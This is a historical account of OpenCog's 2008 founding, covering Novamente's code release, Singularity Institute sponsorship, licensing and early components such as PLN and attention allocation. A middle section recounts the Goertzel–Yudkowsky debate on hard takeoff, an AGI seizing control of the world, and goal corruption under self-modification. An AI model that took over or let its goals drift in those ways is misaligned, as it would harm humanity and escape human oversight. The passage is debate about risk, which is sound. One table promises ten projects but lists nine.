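# The founding of OpenCog in 2008

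## From Novamente's private code to an open-source project

OpenCog is an open-source software project whose members want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can learn and reason across many kinds of tasks at or above human level. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician turned AI entrepreneur, started it in 2008 with David Hart and a few programmers. Its first code came from Goertzel's company, Novamente LLC, and much of its initial funding came from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

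The name "OpenCog" refers to four things. The OpenCog Framework is software that provides a shared base for running AI programs. OpenCogPrime is Goertzel's design for a complete thinking machine that would run on the framework. The OpenCog project is the group of paid and volunteer developers who write the code, and the OpenCog Foundation is a nonprofit founded some years later.

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aimed to make advanced AI turn out well for humanity. Goertzel was its Director of Research while also running Novamente, the other party to the arrangement that produced OpenCog.

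### Goertzel, Webmind and Novamente

Most AI programs of the 2000s did one thing, such as classify documents or play a game. In Norm Nason's interview *Ben Goertzel* (2007), Goertzel called these programs "narrow AI" because a programmer has to change them before they can take on a new kind of problem. An AGI would cope with unfamiliar problems by itself. Some prominent researchers, including Marvin Minsky, thought that a large enough collection of narrow programs would add up to general intelligence, but Goertzel held that building a general system is a different kind of problem and that someone has to design such a system as a whole.

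Goertzel had already tried once to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) recalls that he and five co-founders got the seed money for Webmind Inc. in early 1998 from the family of one of the six. The money would last about three months, so they turned pieces of the unfinished system into a product that predicted financial markets from the news. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* brought in private investors, venture capital followed in 1999, and Webmind grew to more than 120 employees. Webmind's managers blamed its collapse on an overseas media firm that withdrew from a multimillion-dollar investment while arranging the transfer. The company closed on 2 April 2001, more than a year before the date it had set for completing its thinking machine. Over 30 engineers in Brazil kept working in the hope of a successor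 company.

Goertzel founded Novamente LLC the same year. The firm had a little over twenty people, according to the profile *Ben Goertzel* (2008), and for its first five years it supported itself by consulting in any field that would pay, from bioinformatics to computational finance. Its clients included the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control. In early 2007 it gave up this varied work to concentrate on virtual agents, which are software-controlled characters in online worlds such as Second Life. Goertzel told Nason that a small firm does better in a narrow market, and that this market also suited his long-term aim because the residents of a virtual world could teach an infant AI.

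The Novamente Cognition Engine was the company's attempt at such an AI. Goertzel argued that any one of its main learning algorithms could in principle produce a thinking machine, but that the number of combinations to search grows exponentially as problems become more complex, beyond what any realistic computer can handle. In the Novamente design, the algorithms hand subproblems to one another, which he expected to keep the search manageable except on very large problems. Sharing work this way requires a common memory and a way to decide which algorithm runs when, both of which OpenCog would later offer to everyone.

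Goertzel told Nason that his team had got the design right and that he knew of nobody else who had. He based this on conference papers and a philosophy of mind, and had no results from a running system at anything like human level. Outsiders could hardly check the claim, because the full description was in a private 350-page manuscript. Goertzel said he kept debating whether to publish it or keep it secret.

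### What Novamente opened and what it kept

The same interview mentions OpenCog as a plan. The Singularity Institute, Novamente and others were considering a joint release of software tools for AGI research, which would include "versions of some of Novamente's core cognitive algorithms" alongside other developers' work. Novamente released only selected code under a free-software licence, not the whole Cognition Engine, and kept the copyright in what it released.

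In a 2008 thread on the developers' mailing list, *preparing to move opencog to public VCS*, Hart asked the programmers to label every file with its copyright. (A VCS, or version-control system, stores a program's source code and its history.) Recent work that the Singularity Institute had paid for would carry the institute's copyright, and everything else would carry the line "Copyright (C) 2002-2007 Novamente LLC". An owner can publish code under a free licence and still use it in a commercial product, and Novamente had such a product. In the September 2008 profile, Novamente's virtual agents still run on the "proprietary Novamente Cognition Engine". UMBC ebiquity's biography *Ben Goertzel*, from about the same time, also credits him with two separate systems, one open-source and one proprietary.

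The selected code was not all released at once. Probabilistic Logic Networks, a method of reasoning with uncertain statements that was central to Goertzel's plans, was still being ported in the summer of 2008. In *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), a blog post published by Google that November, Goertzel reported "a lot of progress" on porting it from "a proprietary codebase", which implies that the work was unfinished. At least one outsider who tried the early code complained of missing pieces.

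The documents moved in a similar way. In May 2008, Joel Pitt, one of the first OpenCog programmers, got permission from Goertzel's colleague Cassio Pennachin to copy material from Novamente's private wiki. Goertzel then promised, in *Wiki material from Vettatech to Opencog.org?* (2008), to bring over "large subsets" of the company's internal book on its design. Meanwhile, other programmers cleaned up the code for outside readers, removing "crufty and embarrassing bits", according to a developer's post on Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects.

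### The framework and the design

The OpenCog Framework is the general-purpose part. *The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki, likens it to an operating system. An ordinary operating system gives memory and processor time to independent programs, and the framework was meant to do the same for AI algorithms. Its two main components, both written in C++, were AtomSpace, which holds knowledge, and the CogServer, which runs the algorithms.

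AtomSpace keeps knowledge in the computer's working memory as a network of nodes and links. A node stands for a thing or a concept, and a link for a relation. Take the fact that cats are animals. AtomSpace needs a node for "cat", a node for "animal" and a link of the type "inheritance" from one to the other. In simplified notation:

```
InheritanceLink   (strength 0.98, confidence 0.90)
    ConceptNode "cat"
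    ConceptNode "animal"
```

The two numbers, which are only illustrative here, make up the link's truth value. Strength is an estimate of how often the relation holds, and confidence reflects how much evidence supports that estimate. Nodes and links are both called "atoms", and a link can connect any atoms, including other links. AtomSpace can therefore hold a statement about another statement, such as that Ann believes cats are animals. Developers could also create atoms by hand. One wrote on Open Hub that he had added a command line for this, using Scheme, a dialect of the programming language LISP.

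The wiki advertised AtomSpace as a hybrid of symbolic and connectionist knowledge. The cat example is symbolic because it has named concepts and a definite relation between them. Connectionist knowledge is closer to what a neural network contains, which is numerical weights that change with experience. AtomSpace can also store this kind of knowledge, because algorithms can keep adjusting the numbers on a link. One early link type, the HebbianLink, existed largely for that purpose, and a plug-in updated its truth values as the program ran.

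These plug-ins, which the project calls "MindAgents", are supposed to do the system's thinking. The CogServer runs them in a repeating cycle. Each MindAgent reads some atoms, adds or changes others, and stops, leaving its changes in AtomSpace for the next one to use. Two algorithms by different authors can therefore build on each other's results even if neither author planned for it, though the framework doesn't guarantee that they will do so usefully.

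The framework doesn't commit a user to Goertzel's theory of mind either, but OpenCogPrime does. Hart (2008), in *OpenCog Prime Wikibook and Roadmap*, announced it on 6 August 2008 as a design for a thinking machine that would run on the framework and serve as its model application. Goertzel published the design as an online book, *OpenCog Prime: Design for a Thinking Machine* (2008). In a post that Open Hub preserves, he described it as "heavily based" on the design that Novamente had developed between 2001 and 2008. So within ten months of wondering aloud whether to keep his manuscript secret, he had put much of its substance online, and he planned to lead weekly chat sessions on the book, chapter by chapter, from September. The book contained only the design, and the software to implement it had to come from the framework, from code that Novamente chose to release, or from new programming.

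### The stated goals

Hart and Goertzel presented the framework in *OpenCog: A Software Framework for Integrative Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper appears among the workshop papers of AGI-08, the first conference on AGI, held in Memphis in March 2008. Hart and Goertzel wanted to advance the development and testing of powerful and responsible AGI. "Integrative" refers to combining several kinds of algorithm in one system, which had also been Novamente's approach.

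In the Singularity Institute's newsletter, *February 2008 Update*, executive director Tyler Emerson promised scientists and programmers a "common platform" for writing and sharing AI programs. People could combine programs for OpenCog to experiment or to get better results than each would achieve alone. Emerson named Linux and Python as models for how to run the project. After version 1.0, it would be open to replacement parts and even rival cognitive architectures if they met its code standards.

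By early 2009 the wiki listed a longer-term goal alongside the common platform, the "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI", including "tools and protocols for AGI safety". The same wording appears in ferrouswheel's *OpenCog* (2009), a January listing in a directory of machine-learning software, so it was evidently the project's standard description of itself. The safety part of the goal was much less developed than the rest. The wiki's front page names a reasoning system, a language processor and an interface to a virtual world among OpenCog's parts, but no safety tool. One possible reason appears in Emerson's newsletter, where he expected early OpenCog to fall so far short of AGI that the deeper ethical questions would arise in practice only later.

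### When outsiders could first download the code

In January 2008, the Singularity Institute began paying two programmers, Gustavo Gama and Pitt, to work on OpenCog. The public release came later. Some accounts date it to 21 January, but that is the date of an early revision in the code's version history, which shows only that a programmer saved a change.

Evidence from the following months points to a later release. At the end of February, Emerson wrote that the first release had no date yet. According to a wiki update for March, the framework was due in the second half of the year, with parts to appear "incrementally" before then. The archive of OpenCog's developer list has automatic build messages from 20 March onward, so the programmers had code they could compile and test among themselves. In early May, Goertzel was still writing in *OpenCog documentation* (2008) about what would happen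 "once the code and docs are released".

Google had accepted OpenCog into its Summer of Code, a programme that pays students to write open-source software. The students were due to start on 26 May and needed access to the code, so on 18 May Hart proposed moving it from a private repository at Vetta Labs, whose server also hosted Novamente's mailing list, to Launchpad, a public hosting site. He suggested Friday 23 May as the target date.

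On 20 May Gustavo Gama reported that he had copied the main line of the private repository to Launchpad with an import tool. Such tools normally preserve old revisions and their original dates, which would explain why the public site has a change dated January, when it did not yet hold any OpenCog code. The next day Gama gave the list an address for fetching the code, though he thought it was read-only, and Hart wrote of the students who would use "the public repository".

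Outsiders could therefore first download the main body of OpenCog on about 20 or 21 May 2008. A separate component may have been available earlier, given the wiki's remark about incremental release. Version 1.0 took longer than planned. OpenCog was still listed as "pre-1.0" in January 2009, after the half-year in which the framework was due for release.

### The licence

OpenCog's licence changed before most people could have used the software. In their conference paper, Hart and Goertzel announced that the framework would be released under version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL lets anyone use and modify a program, but anyone who distributes a modified copy must also share its source code.

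By April the plan had changed. When version 3 of the GPL came up on the developers' list, Hart answered in *OpenCog repositories* (2008) that it was complicated, and that the best choice so far looked like the Affero GPL, version 3. The Free Software Foundation had published this variant a few months earlier to close a gap in the ordinary GPL, which lets a company modify a program and run it on a public server without sharing the changes, because nobody receives a copy. The Affero GPL requires the company to offer its modified source to the people who use the program over the network.

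Hart argued for two additions to the licence. The first was an exception letting plug-ins under other licences, such as Apache 2.0, connect to OpenCog's core, so that a researcher could write a MindAgent without adopting the Affero terms for it. The second was an agreement under which contributors would share their copyright with the Singularity Institute. The institute could then change the licence later, or sell proprietary licences to "Novamente LLC and other companies". With such a licence, Novamente could have used outsiders' improvements in closed products, which the Affero GPL alone would not have allowed.

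He did not explain why he preferred the Affero version to the plain GPL, but the likely reason is Novamente's market, which was virtual agents in online worlds. That software runs on a company's servers and customers never receive a copy, so a competitor would have had few obligations under the plain GPL.

Apache 2.0 also appears in Google's 2008 Summer of Code listing as OpenCog's preferred licence. This is hard to reconcile with Hart's messages, in which Apache is a licence for plug-ins and never for the core. One plausible explanation, though only a guess, is that Google's form had Apache already filled in. Bartlett (2008) noticed that Google's page also showed Apache 2.0 for Boost, an unrelated collection of C++ software, and asked on Boost's mailing list whether this was a typo. The version of the directory that Google now keeps online lists Boost under its own licence.

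On 18 May Hart settled the licence for the code, putting all of it under the Affero GPL, version 3, with the exception for plug-ins. Gama added the licence and the copyright headers before he imported the code to Launchpad, so it carried Affero terms there from the first day. Google's *The OpenCog Foundation*, an entry in the 2014 Summer of Code listing, still gave the licence as the Affero GPL.

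## The Singularity Institute's sponsorship and why it ended

The Singularity Institute began paying for OpenCog's code in January 2008. By October 2010 the Institute had decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, and Goertzel had given up his title there.

### What the Institute provided

Emerson announced the sponsorship in his newsletter of 28 February 2008, where he called OpenCog a "long term initiative" and named four people who would work on it. Goertzel would lead the project and Hart would help him manage it. Hart too had a title at the Institute, Director of Open Source Projects. Goertzel also headed Novamente and the bioinformatics firm Biomind, and Hart headed Atlantis Blue. Pitt, an AI engineer working on a PhD, and Gama, a systems programmer, would help them create the first release.

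According to OpenCog's wiki, the Institute's money paid for the programmers, Gama full time and Pitt part time. The wiki lists the Institute as a "major contributor of funding" and Novamente as a major contributor of "personnel and other resources". Goertzel later wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) that the two organisations had "seed-funded" the project. The term seems right, because the support was far below what he thought a thinking machine would need. In an online discussion while the Institute was still paying, he estimated that $10 million a year for a decade would be ample, and that $1.5 million a year might be enough if the work went very well.

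Neither Emerson nor the wiki gives the sum. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the Institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009, lists no payment for OpenCog. The programmers' pay may be part of a larger total, since the Institute filed a shorter form for 2008 than for 2007 or 2009, and the donor urged it to itemise its programme costs.

One full-time and one part-time programmer would have been a considerable expense for the Institute, which was small. In 2007 most of its public support came from three donors, who gave a total of $323,000. Early in 2011 its staff told Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell that its total spending was about $500,000 a year, according to his published notes (Karnofsky 2011).

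### Goertzel's title

Goertzel recalled taking the title of Director of Research "when SIAI was helping fund OpenCog", which would mean 2008. But *Open Source AI*, a paper that University of Wisconsin computer scientist Bill Hibbard wrote for the AGI-08 conference, dates the appointment to early 2007. Hibbard was writing only about a year after the event, so his date is probably more accurate. If so, Goertzel had the title before OpenCog existed.

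Goertzel's title suggested more authority than he had. An undated biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page describes him as "responsible for overseeing the direction of the Institute's research division", but by his own account he directed no research there except OpenCog. Other people ran the rest, and occasional talk of working in a more unified way came to nothing, which he considered normal for a small organisation. He had explained earlier that the Institute invited him to build a separate AGI programme alongside the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, its founder and best-known researcher.

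In online comments attributed to him, Yudkowsky described an even weaker connection. He wrote that Goertzel never drew a salary from the Institute and had long opposed its ideas, and that Emerson had at one point thought it would be good to fund one of Goertzel's projects. Yudkowsky was objecting to someone who had called Goertzel a former researcher at the Institute, so he had a reason to play the relationship down. But his statement about the salary fits the other evidence, since Goertzel never claimed to have had one and, according to the wiki, Novamente supplied staff.

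Other comments attributed to Yudkowsky suggest a motive for the sponsorship. People had told the Institute that they wouldn't support an organisation that developed no code, and others had complained that Yudkowsky lacked academic credentials. The Institute then had OpenCog and a research director with a doctorate, but in his view neither made it noticeably more credible. Only association with famous people, such as the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, seemed to help. This is one insider's view and doesn't establish why Emerson approved the money.

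### The safety question in 2008

Emerson's newsletter had a short section headed "OpenCog Safety". He predicted that early OpenCog would be nowhere near AGI and acknowledged "obvious risks" in open-source development as a system becomes more intelligent. He said the Institute's staff were heavily involved in analysing the problem, and he expected it to be a major topic at the workshop after AGI-08. He didn't describe the risks or say when the project should stop publishing its code.

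That position made sense if AGI was a long way off. But Goertzel thought his OpenCogPrime design was reasonably likely to produce human-level AGI in about three to ten years, given enough money. If he was right, the Institute would have had to settle the question fairly soon.

Emerson pointed his readers to Hibbard's paper as the case for openness. Hibbard started from the premise that whoever designs a superhuman AI acts as an agent for all of humanity, whether or not they see it that way. Such people would be strongly tempted to serve themselves, and the usual protection against corrupt agents is to make their decisions public. For an AI, that includes publishing the design. This would also let many people search the design for errors and reassure voters that experts they trust had been able to examine it.

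Malicious or incompetent people can use a published design too. Hibbard replied to this objection that well-meaning developers would have to outcompete them, with the support of democratic governments that control far more technology than anyone else. He expected gradual progress up to human level, then possibly years or decades before an explosive rise in intelligence, because a new mind has to spend time learning about the world. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, whose designs governments keep secret. He argued that an elite gains little from using such weapons but could use an AI it kept to itself to gain power and stop anyone else from building one.

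Hibbard's main evidence for the good effects of openness was his own experience of releasing Vis5D, a scientific visualisation program, as open source in 1989. None of his fears about doing so came true. He admitted that this was anecdotal. It is also a poor test, since people could do little harm with Vis5D.

Hibbard criticized the Institute itself. He wrote that Yudkowsky had expressed contempt for politics and public opinion while insisting that AI must follow strict constraints. He asked who would enforce the constraints if not governments, and whether the Institute meant to build an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react. He saw Goertzel's appointment and the sponsorship of OpenCog as signs that the Institute's leadership was becoming more diffuse.

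Seven months after the OpenCog announcement, Yudkowsky (2008) described in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* how he had realized he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready to build an AI. He wrote that this is hard to admit because both the public and other AGI researchers are interested in projects with code and programmers. His own institute was paying for such a project, OpenCog, at the time.

The Singularity Institute's staff made their most direct case against publishing AGI work in 2011, when Karnofsky asked why they had no patents or commercial products. Their mission was to see that someone built "friendly" AI, meaning AI that reliably serves human interests, before anyone built the unfriendly kind. Releasing knowledge "with general applicability for building AGI" could therefore be dangerous and work against the mission. The reasoning seems to be that a better general-purpose algorithm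 helps careless developers at least as much as careful ones, and the careless ones don't have to wait for a solution to the safety problem. Karnofsky was sceptical because he thought a group with real insight into AGI could prove its competence by publishing and selling harmless by-products such as speech recognition or translation software. The staff broadly disagreed but said they were still discussing it among themselves.

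This argument applies directly to OpenCog, whose purpose was to give everyone general-purpose tools for building AGI. Yudkowsky had gone further in January 2005, when he wrote that everyone would die if Novamente's system succeeded. When later asked how he reconciled this with Goertzel's position at the Institute, he reportedly replied that he and Goertzel each considered the other "mostly harmless", in his case only because he didn't expect Goertzel to succeed. Someone who believed that could tolerate the sponsorship without accepting any of Hibbard's reasons for it.

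### How the support ended

Goertzel's 2010 essay gives the fullest account of how the sponsorship ended. He wrote that the relationship "diminished substantially" when Emerson handed leadership of the Institute to Michael Vassar. The Institute then decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus. Goertzel kept his title for a while, concluded that it made no sense when he was directing no research there, and stayed on as an adviser.

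He gave no dates for these steps, but other evidence narrows them down. Emerson was still executive director at the end of February 2008, and Vassar probably took over around the start of 2009. OpenCog's wiki still listed the Institute as a major funder in early 2009, though sponsor lists often go out of date. That summer the Institute hosted OpenCog's students in Google's Summer of Code, which Google paid for. In October 2009 Goertzel spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, and a list of its talks in *SIAI* gives his title as Director of Research. He therefore gave up the title between then and 29 October 2010, when he published the essay. The last payment to a programmer could have come well before that.

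By early 2011 the Institute's research was almost entirely theoretical. Staff told Karnofsky that they were working on decision theory and on how a program could keep rewriting itself without changing its overall goal. They hoped to assemble a team later to build a friendly AI, at a cost of several million dollars a year. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011) page still included "System Design and Implementation", but mainly as a second phase. The Institute still hoped to build an AI but wanted the theory first, whereas OpenCog's developers were already writing the software and expected to learn from it.

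Money may have been part of the reason. The Institute ran a deficit in 2008, its only one in the years the prospective donor examined, and reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009. But the deficit looks like planned spending of the previous year's surplus, and the Institute started a new programme for visiting researchers in 2009, so it evidently still had money for things it considered important.

### The "Scary Idea" essay

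OpenCog survived the loss of its sponsor. In *what would it take to move rapidly* (October 2010), Goertzel reported that the project seemed to have at least minimal funding for the next couple of years. This was probably the post that drew many hostile comments from readers influenced by the Institute. Several commenters hoped that OpenCog would fail so that it wouldn't kill everybody, and one compared building an AGI without complete certainty of its safety to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel wrote his essay in response.

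Goertzel defined the "Scary Idea" as the claim that developing advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is highly likely to end the human race against its will. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he objected to "highly likely" and pointed out that Kurzweil, an adviser to the Institute, didn't accept the idea either. He complained that he had never found a clear argument for it in the Institute's writings, so he assembled one from four premises he had often heard. He worded the premises himself, though Yudkowsky had already defended something close to each.

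The first premise is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this fairly plausible, but he wondered whether great intelligence might tend to bring a sense of connection with other beings, and he admitted that he didn't know. Yudkowsky believed that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so an AI could understand people perfectly well and still prefer to use their atoms for something else.

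According to the second, human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon come to have little or no respect for them. Goertzel doubted this because human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out even one part could ruin the result. For example, an AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Goertzel's evidence is weak against this example because the historical changes all took place among humans, who have similar brains, and an AGI need not have a brain like theirs.

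In a "hard takeoff", an AGI that can improve itself becomes vastly more intelligent before people can stop it. Goertzel thought this was possible but wouldn't put a probability on it. He considered it very unlikely until an AGI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. He argued that the gap between a dull person and a brilliant one is tiny on a scale of all possible minds, so an AI might cross it too quickly for anyone to act on the warning signs.

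The last premise is that a hard takeoff will probably go badly unless the AGI began with a provably friendly design. Goertzel had no firm view of the odds, which he thought would depend on features of the AGI that people could discover only by experimenting with early systems. The Institute's interest in proof came from the problem of self-modification, because small risks add up over many changes. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each rewrite has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting the AI's goal. The chance that the goal survives 10,000 rewrites is then

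(1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

or a little over a third. Ordinary testing can't easily rule out a fault that rare, but a valid proof could, as long as its assumptions held.

Goertzel doubted that anyone could produce such a proof. Physicists may revise the laws it relies on, and nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a mathematically precise goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware must be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own GOLEM design might be provably safe but would need far too much computing power to be practical.

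Yudkowsky had faced a similar objection from the AI researcher Shane Legg, who had a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. By Hibbard's account, Yudkowsky answered that he only wanted to prove that the AI would keep its friendly intentions. Hibbard didn't think this helped, because an AI's intentions are themselves stored in physical hardware. Yudkowsky's narrower aim avoids having to predict everything the AI will bring about, but it doesn't answer Goertzel's question of how to write down the right intentions.

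Goertzel's alternative was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and study their ethics along with their intelligence. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over other technologies. He was more worried about people misusing early AGIs than about hard takeoffs, and he thought delay would do harm too, since AGI could help cure diseases that kill people every day. The plan depends heavily on his answer to the third premise. Researchers would learn a great deal from the experiments at modest risk if takeoff is gradual, but one of the experiments might be the disaster if an early system could improve itself suddenly.

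The two sides continued the argument in public. In January 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) began with what Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, had in common, including the belief that humanity was already on a risky course. Goertzel stayed committed to openness. On a later web page, he recommends Hibbard's paper and his own 2012 article with Pitt on how to make open-source AGI more likely to be friendly.

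### Whether the disagreement ended the funding

When Goertzel discussed OpenCog's funding, he mentioned the Institute's change of leader and change of focus, but he didn't say that fear of the project lay behind either. The best evidence that the Institute dropped OpenCog because it considered the project dangerous is a remark in his essay. Anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea, he wrote, would avoid practical AGI work, and "for this reason" the Institute's researchers weren't doing any. But this is an opponent's explanation of their research in general.

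The timing also suggests that the disagreement was not the whole explanation. Yudkowsky had called Novamente's work potentially fatal three years before the Institute began paying for OpenCog, and it paid anyway. The leadership then changed. If the funding was Emerson's idea, OpenCog lost its main supporter when he left, and the researchers who remained had little reason to defend it. Their views on safety probably made the project easier to drop, but Vassar's reasons are unknown. There was no open break. Goertzel wrote in 2010 that the Institute had been "quite good to me", and he and Vassar were then serving together on the board of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation.

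## The first developers and the 2008 Google Summer of Code

The Institute funded Gama and Pitt, but other people also wrote OpenCog's early code. About a dozen people posted to OpenCog's developer list between March and September 2008, and most of them had some tie to Novamente.

### The programmers and their employers

Gama looked after the systems that everyone else's work depended on. His *Weekly report* (2008) of 19 September lists merging other people's changes, repairing the build system and making installable packages for Ubuntu, a version of Linux. He also spent "an obscene amount of time" on a failure that turned out to be a bug in someone else's software. Pitt, who had another contract on the side, wrote the code for attention allocation and then helped bring PLN over from Novamente. Linas Vepstas worked mainly on language. Hart ran the mailing lists and the code repository.

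Several of the other developers had ties to Novamente. By 2009 Cassio Pennachin, who had a strong say in what entered the main code, was running Vetta Labs, the company whose server had held OpenCog's private repository. Andre Senna had written a guide for Novamente's programmers. When Pitt began a similar guide for OpenCog in May 2008, Gama sent him links to Novamente's versions on Vetta Labs' internal website. Moshe Looks and Nil Geisweiller wrote much of MOSES, a learning program that Novamente also used, and Ari Heljakka had written PLN code for Novamente.

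Some of the developers had moved on but still helped. Heljakka was chief technology officer of Dream Broker, a Finnish company, by August 2008. In March 2009, Looks was writing from a Google email address and Hart from a Novamente one. OpenCog and Novamente also shared conversations. Several threads on the OpenCog list carry the tag of Novamente's mailing list, including one from June 2008 titled "Vacations".

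A few outsiders got involved once the code was public. On 28 May, about a week after the move to Launchpad, Hart started a thread about changes from a user named QuantumG. Trent Waddington, who apparently had no tie to Novamente, reported a possible memory bug in June and joined the discussion of a Windows version.

### Attention allocation

An AtomSpace can hold far more atoms than a computer can examine in one cycle, so the system needs a way to choose among them. Pitt spent the first months of 2008 on this problem. In a blog post on Open Hub, he explained that knowing which atoms matter helps the program decide what to forget and where to direct PLN's reasoning.

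His code treats importance as money. Each atom has a balance of short-term importance, which affects how much processor time it gets, and a separate balance of long-term importance, which affects whether it stays in memory. *Economic Attention Networks*, by Ikle, Pitt and colleagues, compares the method to the spread of activation through certain neural networks, though those have only one kind of activation. In every cycle, a MindAgent pays wages to the atoms in use and collects rent. *Economic Attention Allocation*, which Pitt wrote as ferrouswheel, adds that the total amount of importance stays the same.

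In an example with invented figures, "cat", "animal" and "volcano" each start with 10 units of short-term importance, and rent is 2 units per cycle, so the MindAgent collects 6 units each cycle. If a reasoning process is using "cat" and "animal", they get 3 units each in wages and finish the first cycle with 11, while "volcano" drops to 8. After five such cycles, "volcano" has none left and the other two have 15 each, so the total is still 30.

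MindAgents decide which atoms have been useful and reward them with what Pitt called "stimulus". A poor algorithm could abuse this by giving its own atoms too much stimulus. In July 2008 Pitt and Goertzel therefore decided to convert stimulus into importance after each MindAgent runs, at a rate that depends on how much importance that MindAgent has to give away. A MindAgent that does little for the system's goals has little importance to give away, so its atoms can't gain much, however much stimulus it gives them.

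Importance also spreads between related atoms. If "cat" and "milk" are often important at the same time, a HebbianLink between them can record this, and some of the importance of "cat" then passes to "milk". A separate MindAgent handles this spreading.

The scheme needed a lot of tuning. With a flat rent, a few atoms could take nearly all the importance, so Pitt experimented with other rent curves. In August he told Heljakka that he had put PLN aside for a few days because he had just had an idea about why attention allocation "wasn't working quite right".

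### How PLN reasons

PLN's most familiar rule is deduction, which combines a link from A to B with a link from B to C to estimate the strength of a link from A to C. The formula is

```
s(AC) = s(AB)·s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) · (s(C) − s(B)·s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))
```

where s(AB) is the share of A's members that belong to B, and s(B) is the share of everything under consideration that belongs to B.

A town has 1,000 people, of whom 200 are students (B) and 300 cycle to work or class (C). Of the students, 180 cycle, so s(BC) is 0.9. The town also has a chess club (A) whose members are 80% students. What fraction of the club's members cycle?

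Among the students in the club, the best guess is 90%. The rest of the club needs a separate estimate. The town has 300 − 180 = 120 cyclists who aren't students, out of 800 non-students, or 15%. The fraction in the formula does this calculation. Putting the two groups together gives

```
s(AC) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.2)
      = 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.15
      = 0.75
```

In a club of 100, this means 72 student cyclists and 3 others.

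The answer assumes that chess club members are as likely to cycle as everyone else, both among students and among non-students. That is reasonable for chess. But if A were the town's cycling club, with the same share of students, the formula would still give 0.75, when the true figure is probably close to 1. PLN makes this independence assumption because it would otherwise need to know how A, B and C overlap, and a system with millions of atoms will rarely have that information for every three of them.

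### Moving PLN out of Novamente

PLN was one of the hardest pieces of Novamente's code to move to OpenCog. In June 2008 Heljakka warned Pitt that it contained much worse problems than the one Pitt had just found, including a central class that Heljakka had meant to clean up "when I have time". Pitt announced in *PLN links now* on 21 July that the code compiled and linked in OpenCog, although its command shell crashed when he ran it. Cesar Marcondes, a Summer of Code student, got the shell running by connecting it to the CogServer, with some of its internal checks switched off.

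The worst problem was a shortcut in the original PLN code, which sometimes requested a fresh copy of an atom already in Novamente's atom table. OpenCog's programmers had removed that option. Heljakka wanted to imitate the old behaviour temporarily, get PLN's tests to pass, and replace the workaround gradually. Pennachin replied that most "temporary" hacks last much longer than anyone wants. He would accept the workaround only if nobody called the port complete until it was gone, and Goertzel agreed. Pennachin also admitted that the team had removed only the worst hacks from the code it had already brought over from Novamente.

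In August PLN was still in a branch outside the main code. By the autumn Pitt had it working on very simple data, according to a post on Open Hub. He began with pairs of words that were statistically associated in text, and PLN inferred further, indirect associations from them. These tests used the older formulas, with one strength and one confidence per link, not PLN's newer "indefinite probabilities", which represent uncertainty about a probability as a range.

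### MOSES and RelEx

MOSES, short for Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search, learns by evolving small computer programs. It tries many variants, keeps those that score best on a task, and uses statistics about what they have in common to produce the next batch. Looks developed it for his doctoral dissertation and published the code on Google's hosting site, outside OpenCog.

MOSES was not part of OpenCog's main code until March 2009, when Geisweiller (2009) announced in *MOSES integrated* that he had finished porting it. He had used the version from the PetBrain, Novamente's software for controlling virtual animals. Pennachin was surprised, because MOSES was already publicly available, and he pointed out that the PetBrain version had been private. Geisweiller would have preferred to keep MOSES separate and have OpenCog link to it. Goertzel put the number of people who wanted MOSES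 on its own at "precisely zero", so he saw little reason to worry about them.

RelEx turns English sentences into statements about how their words relate, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. It relies on the link parser, an open-source program that analyzes a sentence's grammar. Vepstas spent part of the spring of 2008 writing rules to translate RelEx's output into atoms. He also imported WordNet, a database of word meanings, because he wanted OpenCog itself to determine which sense of a word a writer intended.

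### The student projects

Applying to Google's Summer of Code was Hart's idea, according to a post on Open Hub. The Singularity Institute was the official mentoring organisation, so OpenCog's projects appear under its name in Google's directory. *Google Summer of Code 2009* (2009), the next year's call for applicants, reports that students sent in 70 proposals for 11 places, and describes many of the proposals as mediocre and many as great.

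Google's directory lists ten projects. It gives no title for Filip Marić's, so the description below comes from Goertzel's later report.

| Student | Mentor | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Kino High Coursey | Andre Senna | Connecting OpenCog to OpenSim, an open-source virtual world |
| Filip Marić | Predrag Janičić | A new algorithm for the link parser |
| Cesar Marcondes | Joel Pitt | Bayesian and causal networks with indefinite probabilities |
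| Bhavesh Sanghvi | Murilo Queiroz | A graphical interface for OpenBiomind |
| Alesis Novik | Nil Geisweiller | The "Pleasure Algorithm" for MOSES |
| Guo Junfei | Ben Goertzel | Graph algorithms for HyperGraphDB |
| Chen Shuo | Moshe Looks | Improvements to MOSES |
| Rich Jones | David Hart | A web crawler for RelEx and a HyperGraphDB manager |
| Costa Ciprian | Borislav Iordanov | A distributed version of HyperGraphDB |
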